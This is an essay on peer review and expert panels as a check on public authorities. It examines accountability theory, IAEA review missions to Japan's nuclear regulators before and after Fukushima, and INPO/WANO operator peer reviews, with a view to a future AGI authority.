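# Peer Review Missions and Expert Panels as a Check on Public Authorities

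## What it means to answer to fellow experts

Most public authorities in a democracy answer to politicians, and through them to voters. Some also answer to people who do the same kind of work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises missions in which foreign regulators visit a country's nuclear regulator to review its work. Companies that run nuclear plants send engineers to review one another's sites. US agencies submit scientific assessments to expert panels of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body chartered by Congress. These reviewers rarely have the power to give orders. They ask questions, compare the work with the standards of their field and write down their conclusions.

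Whether this kind of scrutiny could work for advanced AI is an open question. The hardest case is an AGI authority, a public body that would run or license the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Elected officials could not freely dismiss the authority's heads. No such authority exists, so the evidence has to come from places where experts already review powerful organisations.

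### Actors and forums

In *Public Accountability* (2005), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens called accountability a "hurrah-word" that nobody can be against. He cited a count of bills before the US Congress in which the word appeared in 50 to 70 titles every two years but hardly ever in the text. He wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether a given agency really has to account to a given committee.

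Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relation in which an actor, either one official or a whole organisation, owes an explanation of its conduct to a forum, the person or body entitled to question and judge it. There are three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, by what procedure and with what result, and gives reasons where something went wrong. In the debate that follows, the forum can ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgment and the actor may face consequences.

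Scholars have argued over whether that last clause belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate might be enough. Bovens (2010) kept it in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. He argued that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. But he avoided the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for complainants without being able to punish anyone.

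Consequences can be informal. Publicity over allegations of nepotism ruined the public image and career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner. Consequences can also come from somebody other than the forum. An audit office exposes waste but usually cannot order an agency to stop it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency's head. Without this allowance, the definition would exclude most expert panels.

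An agency that publishes its files is transparent, but it is not accountable to anyone until a particular forum examines them. Consultation also differs from accountability, because it comes before the decision, whereas a forum judges afterwards. A committee of chemists that helps an agency plan an assessment is giving advice. If the same chemists later examine the finished assessment and the agency has to defend it, they are acting as a forum. Bovens concedes that the distinction is slight in practice, since officials who expect a hostile verdict often adjust their policy before the forum delivers it.

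Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum. Voters, elected representatives and parties are political forums, and the media often act alongside them. Courts are legal forums, and their judgments are the least ambiguous because they rest on detailed written law. Auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen are administrative forums. A professional forum consists of the actor's peers, who share its expertise and judge by the standards of their field. Interest groups, charities and clients can be social forums, though Bovens doubts that many of them can yet pass judgment or impose consequences. An authority that answers to several forums at once has what he calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information and applies different criteria, so work that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

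The professional forums Bovens gives as examples have stronger powers than most panels that review public authorities. A medical disciplinary tribunal can compel a doctor to appear, and it judges that doctor's conduct against a code that binds the whole profession. A visiting team of regulators examines an organisation, often with no power to compel anything. Bovens calls accountability "vertical" where the forum holds formal power over the actor and "horizontal" where the actor gives its account voluntarily. He places "diagonal" accountability between the two, where the forum has little power of its own but reports to a minister or a parliament that has much more.

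### Answerability and controllability

For example, after the head of a chemicals agency sets a safe limit for exposure to a solvent, the law might require her to bring the underlying studies to a panel of toxicologists, answer their questions and hear their verdict. The panel could conclude that she misread the animal data, but it could not dismiss her or change the limit.

She is answerable to the panel because she has a duty to explain and justify her conduct to it, and it may judge her. An actor is controllable, by contrast, if others can direct it, overrule it or remove its leaders. Her minister may have all of these powers and never ask her about solvents. As Bovens points out, control can work through orders, budgets and laws that require no explanation from anybody. Some political scientists merge the two ideas and say that an agent is accountable when its principal, the party that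 gave it its powers, can control it. By that definition she is not accountable to the toxicologists, which seems wrong if their verdict can embarrass the agency into reopening the file.

The two can also change independently. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress may not limit the president to dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling expressly overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that courts had relied on to protect members of other boards. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will,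 but the Court preserved an exception for the central bank on the same day. The ruling gave the president far more control over the agencies, but it did not by itself change what they have to explain to a scientific panel.

The ruling is a serious obstacle for an AGI authority in the United States. Congress could write protection from dismissal into the statute, but courts might well strike it down unless they saw the new body as similar to the Federal Reserve. Other countries, or a group of them acting by treaty, would face different constraints.

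### Why a government might want experts, and why it might not

The obvious reason for officials to answer to fellow experts is that other people can miss technical errors. A legislator can see that a reactor licence came two years late, but it takes an engineer to see that the cooling calculation behind it left out a failure mode. Expert review matters more when an official has more discretion. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, contrast two views of delegated power. In one, an official is an instrument of her principal and fails whenever she departs from what the principal wants. In the other, she is a trustee, who holds power because of her judgment and may rightly do something unpopular if it falls within her office and serves its purpose. They give the example of a judge, who is not expected to simply carry out the wishes of whoever appointed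 her. To assess whether a trustee used her discretion well, a forum has to understand the choice she faced, and for technical choices that requires training.

Experts also do not depend on the next election. Bovens notes that professionals who run public bodies often find political judgment hard to deal with, because its criteria shift with media coverage and coalition building and sometimes emerge only after the event. Derek Lewis, who directed the British prison service, met nearly all the performance targets in his contract but lost his post after IRA prisoners escaped. A panel of experienced prison governors would presumably have weighed both the targets and the escape by standards that Lewis could have known in advance.

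One of two old worries about this is that peers share the blind spots of those they review. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where many agencies that operate with some independence from their ministries answer to outside boards and committees. Schillemans (2008), in *Accountability in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, surveyed 82 agencies, found 60 such arrangements and then studied 13 large agencies through their documents and 90 interviews. Only five of the 60 were boards of experts in the strict sense. His account of how the arrangements work day to day covers boards of commissioners (people with long experience in the agency's field), boards of stakeholders and committees of independent evaluators, so it applies to scientific panels by analogy.

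The analogy is not reassuring. Board members gave between 50 and 100 hours a year to organisations with hundreds or thousands of staff. They worked mostly from papers the agency had already prepared for the ministry, and agency employees staffed their secretariats. They came from the same policy networks as the people whose work they judged. Conversations were cordial, and none of the members Schillemans asked thought it a problem that the agency knew so much more than they did, because they believed friendly relations got them everything they needed. One respondent said of the boards that "the bandwidth of their views is not radically different" from the agency's own. A forum like this will catch a slip but is much less likely to catch an assumption that the whole field makes.

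Still, the friendliness has some benefits. Members told Schillemans that a good relationship got them more information, and he cites a warning from the regulation scholar John Braithwaite that heavy sanctions can make the people under review defensive. Reviewers who want candour may have to give up some distance, and there is no general rule for how much.

The other worry is that nobody elected these experts. Bovens recounts a debate of the 1930s and 1940s in which Herman Finer held that civil servants' first duty is to be subservient to the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich wanted them to respond to needs that the public commonly feels. Neither position obviously makes room for a panel of specialists. *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* (Waldrauch, 1998), a summary of a 1997 conference in Vienna, reports that the political scientist Juan Linz cautioned against relying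 too heavily on courts and independent agencies to restrain governments, because they do not answer to the public themselves, and it also raises the old question of who guards the guardian.

How well expert review works as a form of accountability depends on what the accountability is for. Bovens separates three purposes: letting voters and their representatives control the executive, preventing the abuse of power, and helping public bodies learn from their mistakes. An arrangement can serve one well and another badly. Expert review looks strongest on learning. Schillemans found this with the Dutch boards, and concluded that they added something to ministerial control without replacing it. That conclusion is less reassuring for an authority whose heads no minister can freely dismiss than for a board that a minister still oversees.

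### How a judgment takes effect

If a panel cannot give orders, it depends on others to act on its verdict. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, from courts to capital markets, and the penalty each can impose. For a peer judgment, these mechanisms reduce to four.

Reputation puts pressure on an actor through the people whose cooperation it needs. Non-governmental organisations, for example, rate the quality of the information they get from one another, and a group with poor ratings has trouble finding partners. This can happen without any outsider reading the ratings. Financial pressure is blunter, since a funder can cut the budget, as states do when they withhold their dues from the United Nations, and investors can charge more for capital or refuse it. To exert financial pressure, a panel depends on a funder or lender who reads its findings and attaches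 terms to them.

A regulator or legislature can also act on the panel's verdict with powers that the panel lacks. Dutch ministry officials searched the boards' agendas and minutes for signs of risk, and one minister adopted a board's public advice on what an agency should charge. An official told Schillemans that he would treat open criticism from a board as a rather serious signal, because the agency would have tried so hard to prevent it.

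Publicity is the remaining route, and officials evidently fear it. The evaluation committees published their reports, and newspapers covered them. One ministry's top civil servant tried and failed to block publication, and another ministry managed to see the draft beforehand. Publicity can work even when few people read the reports. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put theirs online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

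Schillemans credited a board with influence only when two independent respondents and a document pointed to the same decision. By this test, the boards changed a fair number of things, such as policies on whistle-blowers and the format of customer surveys, but seldom an agency's strategy. No one he interviewed could remember a board using its formal sanctions. The agencies acted because they anticipated what a minister or a newspaper might do, which suggests that a panel's influence depends largely on how powerful the readers it can alarm are.

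### Five questions for every case

Reviews that look alike on paper can differ a great deal in what they are able to check. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who calls the review? A statute can require one at fixed intervals. Bovens also counts voluntary audits as accountability, but an authority that invites its own reviewers can choose a convenient moment, or decide not to invite them back.
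2. Who picks the reviewers? The Dutch boards normally chose their own new members, often subject to the minister's approval. In a small field the choice may lie between people with ties to the actor and people who do not understand its work.
3. What may they see? Some boards of commissioners had a right to every document, office and employee. Others took what the agency sent them.
4. Who reads the report? Bovens originally made openness to citizens a condition of public accountability, and his definition of 2007 leaves it out, so a confidential review can qualify. But if only the organisation under review reads the report, publicity is closed off, and so in most cases is any action by a legislature.
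5. What follows? The actor can accept the findings, dispute them or shelve them, and somebody has to go back later and find out which. Even then a change may have been on its way before the reviewers arrived, so the timing and the paper trail need checking before the review gets the credit.

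## IAEA reviews of Japan's nuclear regulator, 2007 to 2026

At a government's request, the IAEA sends a team to review the national regulator against IAEA safety standards. Japan has received four such teams, in 2007, 2016, 2020 and 2026. In March 2011, between the first and second visits, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Several inquiries then examined the records of the regulator that the 2007 team had reviewed. The inquiries had more time and legal power than the IAEA team, so their findings offer a rare chance to check a peer review's conclusions.

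### How a mission works

The missions belong to the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which the IAEA began offering in 2006 in place of several narrower services. A team examines the regulator and the related laws and ministries, but does not certify that any reactor is safe. The IAEA's report on the first mission to Japan, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. It also records each step of the procedure.

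A mission begins with an invitation from the host government, which chooses the modules to be reviewed. Japanese officials discussed the purpose and scope of their mission at a meeting in Tokyo in May 2006, more than a year before the main visit. Japan asked for a review of how it regulated nuclear power plants, without radiation protection, and added the regulator's public information work. This scope excluded fuel factories, although a 1999 accident at the JCO fuel plant had killed two workers and prompted several of the reforms the team would review.

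The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then assessed itself by answering an IAEA questionnaire based on two standards, one on a country's laws and government bodies and the other on management. It also sent the reviewers the relevant laws, guides and internal documents. In February 2007 an advance party of three outside experts and two IAEA staff spent four days in Tokyo looking for gaps in the self-assessment. They listed policy questions for the main visit and told NISA what further documents to prepare.

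The advance party also wanted the main team to have "sufficient contact with reality". It suggested meetings with plant operators, local governments and non-governmental organisations, among others, and agreed on the list with NISA. The introduction to the final report mentions visits to one power plant, government bodies and representatives of the nuclear industry, but names no local government or campaign group.

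The main mission ran from 25 to 30 June 2007. Ten outside experts from nine countries interviewed officials, read documents, observed an inspection and visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant. On the last day they presented their conclusions and gave NISA their draft notes. The IAEA issued the final report on 20 December.

Each finding in the report quotes a paragraph of an IAEA standard, followed by a recommendation, a suggestion or a good practice. Recommendations and suggestions are improvements the team considers necessary or desirable, and good practices are things it thinks other countries could copy. The IAEA warns in the report that the number of findings does not measure a regulator's quality and that readers should not compare totals between countries. It repeated the warning in its reports on the 2016 and 2020 missions. The warning is sensible because missions differ in scope,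 but it leaves legislators with no quick way to tell a good result from a bad one.

The reviewers were senior regulators who knew that their own agencies could be reviewed next. André-Claude Lacoste, who led the 2007 team, headed the French regulator, which had hosted the first full-scope IRRS mission the year before. Many reviewers also return. Philippe Jamet gave the closing remarks in 2007 as an IAEA director and led the 2016 mission as a French commissioner. Reviewers from South Africa, Slovenia and Switzerland served in both 2016 and 2020. Returning reviewers know what they asked for last time. They also belong to a small professional circle, like the members of the Dutch boards in Schillemans's study.

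### What the 2007 team wrote about NISA

NISA was formally a special agency attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Both ANRE and METI promoted nuclear power. The IAEA standard required a regulator to be effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology or operate nuclear facilities.

In Suggestion S1, the IAEA team concluded that "NISA is effectively independent from ANRE" and added that the law could reflect this more clearly in future. The team reasoned that the law required the METI minister to put safety first if safety and promotion came into conflict. But the same minister was in charge of energy policy and signed the reactor licences. S1 also covered only half of the standard, because it left out independence from the companies that ran the plants.

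Facts in other chapters could have raised doubts. NISA's "experts" joined in mid-career, mostly from private companies such as manufacturers and plant operators. Its "policy makers" joined METI from university and changed jobs every few years, so an official could regulate reactors for three years and then move to another part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power. The team treated this rotation as a loss of expertise, possibly only a temporary one because the official might come back. It did not consider how expecting to return to the ministry might affect what an official was willing to say to the industry.

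In Recommendation R1, the team asked Japan to clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The Commission, a council in the Cabinet Office, supervised NISA, rechecked its licensing work and wrote many of the guides that NISA applied. A third body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, carried out some inspections. The team found that the responsibilities of these bodies "seem intertwined", although the laws defined them.

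The team was more worried that NISA was too hard on the industry than too close to it. It had the impression that NISA directed and overruled plant operators instead of listening to them, and it advised NISA to build mutual understanding and trust. It listed NISA's "relationship management" programme, which included meetings between the agency's director general and the presidents of the power companies, as a good practice. This praise is hard to reconcile with what the parliamentary inquiry found five years later, although a regulator does need to talk to the companies it regulates, and the programme also covered the public and local communities.

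The team reported that Japan had no legal requirements for severe accidents, meaning events worse than a plant's design had to withstand, because officials considered the plants safe enough through prevention. NISA asked the companies to prepare for such events voluntarily. The team addressed this gap, the one that mattered most at Fukushima, with a suggestion rather than a recommendation. Suggestion S8 was that NISA continue to develop a systematic approach.

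The review was blunter about inspections. Japanese law fixed their type and frequency. Inspectors stationed at a plant could enter at any time, but they could inspect, interview staff and demand certain documents only in set periods. In some cases, their access outside those periods depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. Recommendation R7 called for giving inspectors the authority to inspect at any time, and Suggestion S14 called for a way to change the inspection programme without changing the law.

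A minister who read only the executive summary would have missed the points about inspectors' access and severe accidents. The summary's three main findings were that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, that NISA played a major role in developing it, and that work was under way to improve relations between NISA, the industry and others. It also listed five items for high-priority attention, none of which covered either subject.

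### The parliamentary inquiry of 2012

After the accident the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent investigation commission chaired by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. It reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. The commission called this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. It found that the companies had used their greater knowledge to delay or weaken new rules, and that regulators who had publicly insisted the plants were safe were reluctant to write rules that implied otherwise. It also criticised the decision to put NISA inside METI. The Associated Press (2016) reported in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* that government and private inquiries had also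 blamed collusion.

According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi site could cut off all electricity there. If so, NISA already knew this when the IAEA team arrived in June 2007. The team was reviewing the regulatory system and had no mandate to check one plant's flood defences, so blaming it for missing the tsunami hazard would be unfair. But S1 was a judgment about the regulator's independence, and the commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same agency.

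Part of the explanation is that the two bodies examined different things. The IAEA team compared institutions with a written standard, and a ministry can meet much of such a standard on paper. The commission examined how decisions had come about. Signs of capture by the industry, such as draft rules that are cut back between meetings or a warning that an official agrees not to put in writing, do not appear on an organisation chart.

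The commission also had more time and better access to evidence than the IAEA team. The IAEA team had six days, a self-assessment by NISA, and interviews with people NISA had helped to choose. The commission worked for about six months, held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviewed 1,167 people. It could demand documents, backed if necessary by the Diet's legal powers. It also had hindsight, which makes warning signs easier to spot. Even so, a visiting team that gets its evidence mainly from the regulator has little chance of discovering that the regulator is captured, especially if the regulator's officials do not see themselves as captured.

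The 2007 team noticed some of the symptoms. It wrote that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan, and that power companies had in some cases planned to cover up incidents. It also wrote that NISA had received 36 reports from company staff under a whistle-blowing scheme set up after the JCO accident, several of which revealed faults such as falsified data at TEPCO. The team treated these as problems Japan was already correcting, and called the government's investigation of the cover-ups a "most positive example" of fact-finding.

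### What happened to the advice on inspections

Host countries normally invite a follow-up mission some years after the first to check what has changed, but none went to NISA. In June 2011 an IAEA fact-finding team that visited Japan after the accident recommended a follow-up to the 2007 review, which suggests that it was still outstanding. There is no sign that Japan had asked for one before March 2011. The government had not published a refusal either, and did not need to, because it was not obliged to invite the reviewers back.

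When a new IAEA team arrived in January 2016, Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted it, told reporters that the 2007 mission had also raised the inspection problem and that Japan had never acted on it. This is one official's account, but it is consistent with the rest of the Associated Press article, which reported that the law on on-site inspections was still mostly unchanged five years after the accident. Jamet, who led the 2016 mission, described the inspection rules as complex and rigid and said inspectors should be allowed to go where they want at any time. The 2007 mission had recommended much the same thing in R7.

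R7 was also addressed to the wrong body. Under R7, NISA was to ensure that its inspectors had the authority to inspect at any time, but only the Diet could change the law that restricted them. NISA would have had to persuade its own ministry to sponsor a bill that the power companies had little reason to welcome. In *IAEA Mission Says Japan's Regulatory Body Made Fast Progress, Sees Challenges Ahead*, the IAEA (2016) addressed the equivalent request to the "Japanese authorities" and asked them to amend the legislation.

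### Three missions to the new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012 as a commission legally distinct from the ministries. The 2007 team had treated job rotation as a question of expertise. It was now covered by a rule meant to stop NRA staff from returning to bodies that promote nuclear power. The law requires the NRA to report to the Diet every year through the prime minister and to publish an outline, according to a summary of its annual report.

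The 2016 mission was twice as long as the first and covered more ground, including radiation safety and emergency preparedness. The IAEA sent 19 experts from 17 countries and five of its own staff. They concluded that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency, and that it had quickly built the lessons of Fukushima into its rules on natural hazards and severe accidents, which they listed as a good practice. Their main requests concerned the inspection law, the recruitment and training of competent staff, and safety culture, both at the NRA and in the organisations it regulates. NRA chairman Shunichi Tanaka accepted the criticism on inspections and staffing at the closing press conference.

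The Diet amended the reactor law in 2017, and a follow-up team came in January 2020. By then Japan had established a regular process for updating safety rules and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, an inspection programme that allowed unannounced visits at any time. The inspection programme took full effect that April. The reviewers found that Japan had implemented many of the 2016 recommendations and suggestions, but they still wanted the NRA to finish putting its management system in place. According to World Nuclear News's *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*, they also wanted it to do more on radiation protection for workers and on transport safety, which Japan had added to the review's scope.

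The follow-up team also thought the NRA kept too much distance from the companies. Its leader, Ramzi Jammal of Canada's regulator, encouraged more substantive contact with the industry. In an IAEA press release, he said that frequent communication "does not compromise regulatory independence". The 2007 team had given NISA similar advice thirteen years earlier, before the accident. Regulators who review other regulators seem to favor such contact fairly consistently, but a citizen who had read the 2012 inquiry would not necessarily agree.

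The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) described its preparations for the latest mission in its annual report for the anniversary of the accident. It made the formal request in the 2023 fiscal year and started its self-assessment in January 2025. Departments drafted answers to the IAEA's questions, and colleagues who knew the standards checked them. A preparatory meeting in September fixed the dates and scope. The commissioners debated the self-assessment in October, approved it along with an action plan, and sent it to Vienna on 25 November. A team of 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff reviewed the authority from 26 January to 6 February 2026.

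The NRA reported that, at the end of the visit, the team credited it with clear leadership and transparent decisions. The team singled out the meetings at which the NRA and all the nuclear operators review the results of emergency drills together as a good practice that could be a model for the world. Its requests were less dramatic than in 2016. It asked the NRA to apply a "graded approach" throughout its work, especially in licensing, by matching the strictness of controls to the size of the risk. It also asked the NRA to document its management system better and to use a staffing strategy covering several years to keep the specialists it needs for independent decisions. It asked the government to give the NRA more freedom in hiring and moving staff. The IAEA sent the final report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's web page *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from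 IAEA* (2026), where the authority made the report available.

### How much did the reviews change?

The accident caused most of the changes in Japan. Because of the meltdowns and the inquiries that followed, Japan separated its nuclear regulator from METI and made severe-accident measures compulsory. The 2007 reviewers had not asked for that separation. The 2016 team praised both changes after Japan had made them.

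The reform of inspections is the best evidence that a review can matter. The 2007 advice had no visible effect in the years before the accident. The accident led to a new regulator and stricter requirements for plants, but the inspection law stayed mostly the same. The Diet changed it a little over a year after the 2016 team repeated the advice. The NRA may already have wanted the change, but a foreign team's report still has influence if a regulator that wants stronger powers can use it to persuade legislators. That influence depended on a willing regulator and a public that remembered Fukushima, and the 2007 team had neither.

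The graded approach recommended in 2026 is harder to credit to the IAEA team. The NRA had already concluded, in a self-assessment its commissioners approved in October 2025, that it should apply the approach more actively when licensing power reactors, and it had put this in its action plan. The commissioners discussed the licensing changes twice more before the team arrived in January. The mission gave outside support to a policy the NRA was already developing. On staffing, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (2026), an industry body, reported in September that the NRA had drawn up a personnel strategy to deal with its ageing technical staff. The timing is consistent with the NRA following the team's advice, but the NRA had also been worried about future staff shortages before the mission.

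Others have already used the 2026 findings. In March, before the final report was published, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency had "observed a highly independent regulator". Later in the year a ruling party committee proposed ways to streamline nuclear regulation. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, these included a graded approach, which the forum linked to the IRRS mission, and longer intervals between periodic inspections. The recommendations that the NRA reported from the team do not include longer intervals, so a review meant to strengthen the regulator could lend authority to proposals that go further than the reviewers did.

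Critics in Japan think the NRA is already too lenient. In *Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation*, a presentation, Kanna Mitsuta (2026) of Friends of the Earth Japan argues that the authority meets repeatedly with the industry's association but never with critical experts or citizens' groups. She objects to removing from the reactor law the rule that plants should in principle close after 40 years, and to giving companies extra time to build anti-terrorism facilities. She also cites citizens suing over ageing reactors, who say the NRA assessed the wear of a reactor vessel at the Takahama plant without checking the original test data. Mitsuta is making a campaign group's case, and the government made some of these decisions. But the complaint about data deserves attention because of what had just happened at another plant.

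In February 2025 a whistle-blower told the NRA's secretariat that Chubu Electric had manipulated data used to calculate the strongest earthquake that its Hamaoka plant must withstand. The NRA had been reviewing the company's applications to restart two reactors there since 2015. Its staff questioned the company from May 2025 onwards, and in December Chubu Electric told them that its internal investigation had also found misconduct. On 14 January 2026, twelve days before the IAEA team arrived, the NRA decided to stop reviewing the applications and to order the company to report on the facts. It has said that it will consider improving its review process. Experts had examined the applications for ten years without exposing the manipulation, which came to light only through someone with inside knowledge. The case supports the 2007 team's advice that NISA keep its whistle-blowing scheme.

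### Invited and compulsory reviews

Compulsory reviews are an obvious remedy for a missed follow-up, and Japan was already subject to one when the Fukushima accident happened. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each party to submit a national report for review at meetings held at least every three years. Other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers in groups of countries. The convention also requires each party to separate its regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy, which is close to the standard that the IRRS team applied to NISA.

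Every party to the convention must take part in its review process. But each government writes its own report, no team comes to check it, the debates are confidential and a poor answer carries no penalty. Japan went through this process several times before the accident, most recently in April 2008, and NISA stayed inside METI. The IAEA noted in the 2007 report that the parties had discussed the new IRRS, which involves a visit by a review team, at their 2005 meeting and had acknowledged the importance of such peer reviews.

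The European Union goes further. Since 2009 its members have had to assess their regulatory framework at least once every ten years and invite an international peer review of relevant parts of it. Many of them use an IRRS mission for this purpose. After Fukushima the EU amended the rules through Directive 2014/87/Euratom. Member states must now also review one another on a chosen technical topic at least every six years, starting in 2017 with the ageing of nuclear plants. They have to publish the main results and take appropriate follow-up measures, and a state that has a serious accident must invite a peer review without undue delay. The European Commission can take a government that ignores these duties to the EU's Court of Justice. (WANO, the plant operators' association, also tightened its reviews after Fukushima.)

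EU law would not necessarily have helped with NISA. A country that hosted a mission in June 2007 would have met the ten-year requirement until 2017, so the reviewers need not have returned before the tsunami. The duty to follow up would have been more useful, because Japan never arranged a return visit. Even in the EU, "compulsory" mostly means that a government must invite reviewers, and the government still has a large say in which parts of its framework they examine.

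One argument for keeping such reviews voluntary is that regulators may be more candid when they face no penalty. The 2007 report fits Braithwaite's warning that heavy sanctions make people defensive. NISA, which faced no penalty, let the team see that inspectors depended on gentlemen's agreements, that staff had no formal system for raising concerns internally, and that the law did not cover severe accidents. A hostile audit might have learned less in six days. Another argument is that the IAEA cannot give orders to a regulator, and a government that has invited advice may be readier to act on it. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would have to account for the fact that the agency's safety reviews depend on an invitation, unlike its checks on the diversion of nuclear material.

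Candour did not solve the two most important problems in the Japanese case. The reviewers got the facts about inspections and drew the right conclusion, but Japan did not act on it for about nine years. That problem needed a return visit and a reader with the power to change the law. The other problem was capture. Officials cooperated with the reviewers but had no reason to describe their own agency as captured by the industry. The reviewers needed evidence from outside the regulator, including from critics, company staff and documents that the host had not selected.

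A government should be able to get some of this while keeping the interviews friendly. A statute could fix the date of the follow-up, require publication of the full report and oblige the responsible minister to answer each recommendation before parliament. Governments might respond by agreeing only to narrower reviews, and preventing that would require a fixed minimum scope. Japan already has part of this arrangement. The summary of the NRA's annual report to the Diet covers the 2026 mission, so legislators have a regular occasion to ask what the authority has done about the team's advice, whether or not the IAEA is invited back.

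## Peer reviews among nuclear operators: INPO and WANO

The teams that visited Japan came to review a regulator. Companies that run nuclear plants have a separate system for inspecting one another, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide. These reviews cover how people at a plant do their daily work, and both organisations keep them confidential.

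### Why operators inspect one another

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and US operators founded INPO the same year. Ideastream Public Media (2002), a public broadcaster in Ohio, described INPO's authority as "quasi-regulatory" and noted that the industry had granted it. INPO's confidential incident reports encouraged companies to police themselves and so prevent tighter federal rules, which would have applied to every operator, even those with clean records.

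Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first in-depth account of how the Three Mile Island accident changed the standards, operation and management of US plants. Rees found self-regulation surprisingly successful and called it "communitarian". The companies are hostages of each other in that each one's business depends on how carefully the others run their reactors.

Operators elsewhere learned the same lesson from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Until then, the nuclear world had been split along Cold War lines, WANO's chief executive Peter Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International after he took office in 2016. Utility executives met in Paris in October 1987 to plan a worldwide association, and 144 companies signed its charter in 1989. Each promised to provide information as well as receive it. In 2007 WANO's chairman, William Cavanaugh, reminded members that the safety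 risk to their business depended on their colleagues' reactors as well as their own. His warning proved right after the Fukushima accident four years later, when Japanese companies whose plants the tsunami had not damaged faced long shutdowns, and German operators had to recruit young engineers for an industry their government was closing down.

Operators have a strong reason to want honest reviews of one another. They also have a reason to keep the results private, because bad news about one plant can hurt them all.

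### A plant review, step by step

WANO based its reviews on INPO's. It set up the programme in 1991 and held the first of eight pilot reviews at the Paks plant in Hungary in February 1992. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes the procedure as it stood about a decade later. The three were outside researchers who worked from WANO documents and meetings with its staff in Paris.

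At that time a review began with a request from the plant. WANO staff made a preparatory visit, and the plant prepared an information package for each reviewer. The team typically had a leader, a deputy and two reviewers for each area of work, such as operations, maintenance or radiological protection. The reviewers came from other nuclear plants and were reimbursed only for their direct costs, so the system relied on goodwill from them and their employers.

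The visit took about three weeks. The reviewers spent the first week training and getting to know the plant. In the second week they watched people work, talked to them, and compared what they saw with WANO's written performance objectives and criteria. The team met every day and tested each observation by asking "so what". It also met plant staff daily to check that it had recorded the facts correctly. In the third week the reviewers sorted out open questions and drafted their findings, and an "exit representative" joined them to make sure they agreed with one another.

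The team leader and the exit representative then took three to five weeks to finish the report. The leader presented it to the plant manager and the company's chief executive, and usually came back 12 to 18 months later to see what had changed.

INPO's notes on its December 1985 review of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania are an example of what reviewers write. The notes appear in correspondence that John Austin (1988), a senior executive of the plant's owner, sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. One performance objective was that managers and supervisors should monitor station activities to improve them. INPO found that managers were not involved enough in the day-to-day watching and coaching of staff, and recommended that they frequently observe operations and maintenance. The reviewers also noted a related finding from the year before.

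Repeats of this kind are common, and WANO staff told Wahlström and his colleagues that they were unsure how best to deal with them. The researchers offered three possible reasons: the findings may be too abstract to act on, they may reflect dilemmas that have no good solution, or the plant may be too busy with urgent work. All three are plausible, but they leave out the possibility that a company disagrees with the reviewers and waits for them to leave.

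The researchers also noticed that, although WANO had written criteria, reviewers relied heavily on unwritten standards of good practice from their own plants. These standards help an experienced operator spot a bad habit that no checklist mentions, but they help less when everyone in the industry has the same habit. The Dutch boards that Schillemans studied had the same weakness. Wahlström and his colleagues suggested occasionally inviting safety managers from airlines, chemical plants or health care. WANO's policy then was to invite only people from other nuclear plants, to build trust with the host.

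About half of the world's nuclear plants had hosted a WANO review by early 2000. Reviews were still voluntary in 2003, although the researchers mentioned "mounting pressure" on plants to have one. In February 2010, WANO told its members that it had reached every commercial plant. Reviews had become mandatory by 2013, when the journalist Will Dalrymple interviewed WANO's leaders. In response to Fukushima, WANO was then moving from a six-year to a four-year cycle and planned to add a follow-up visit at the halfway point from 2014.

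### What gives the judgment its force

INPO cannot order a company to close a reactor or dismiss a manager. The Peach Bottom correspondence shows three other sources of pressure, and an INPO for AI would need a counterpart for each.

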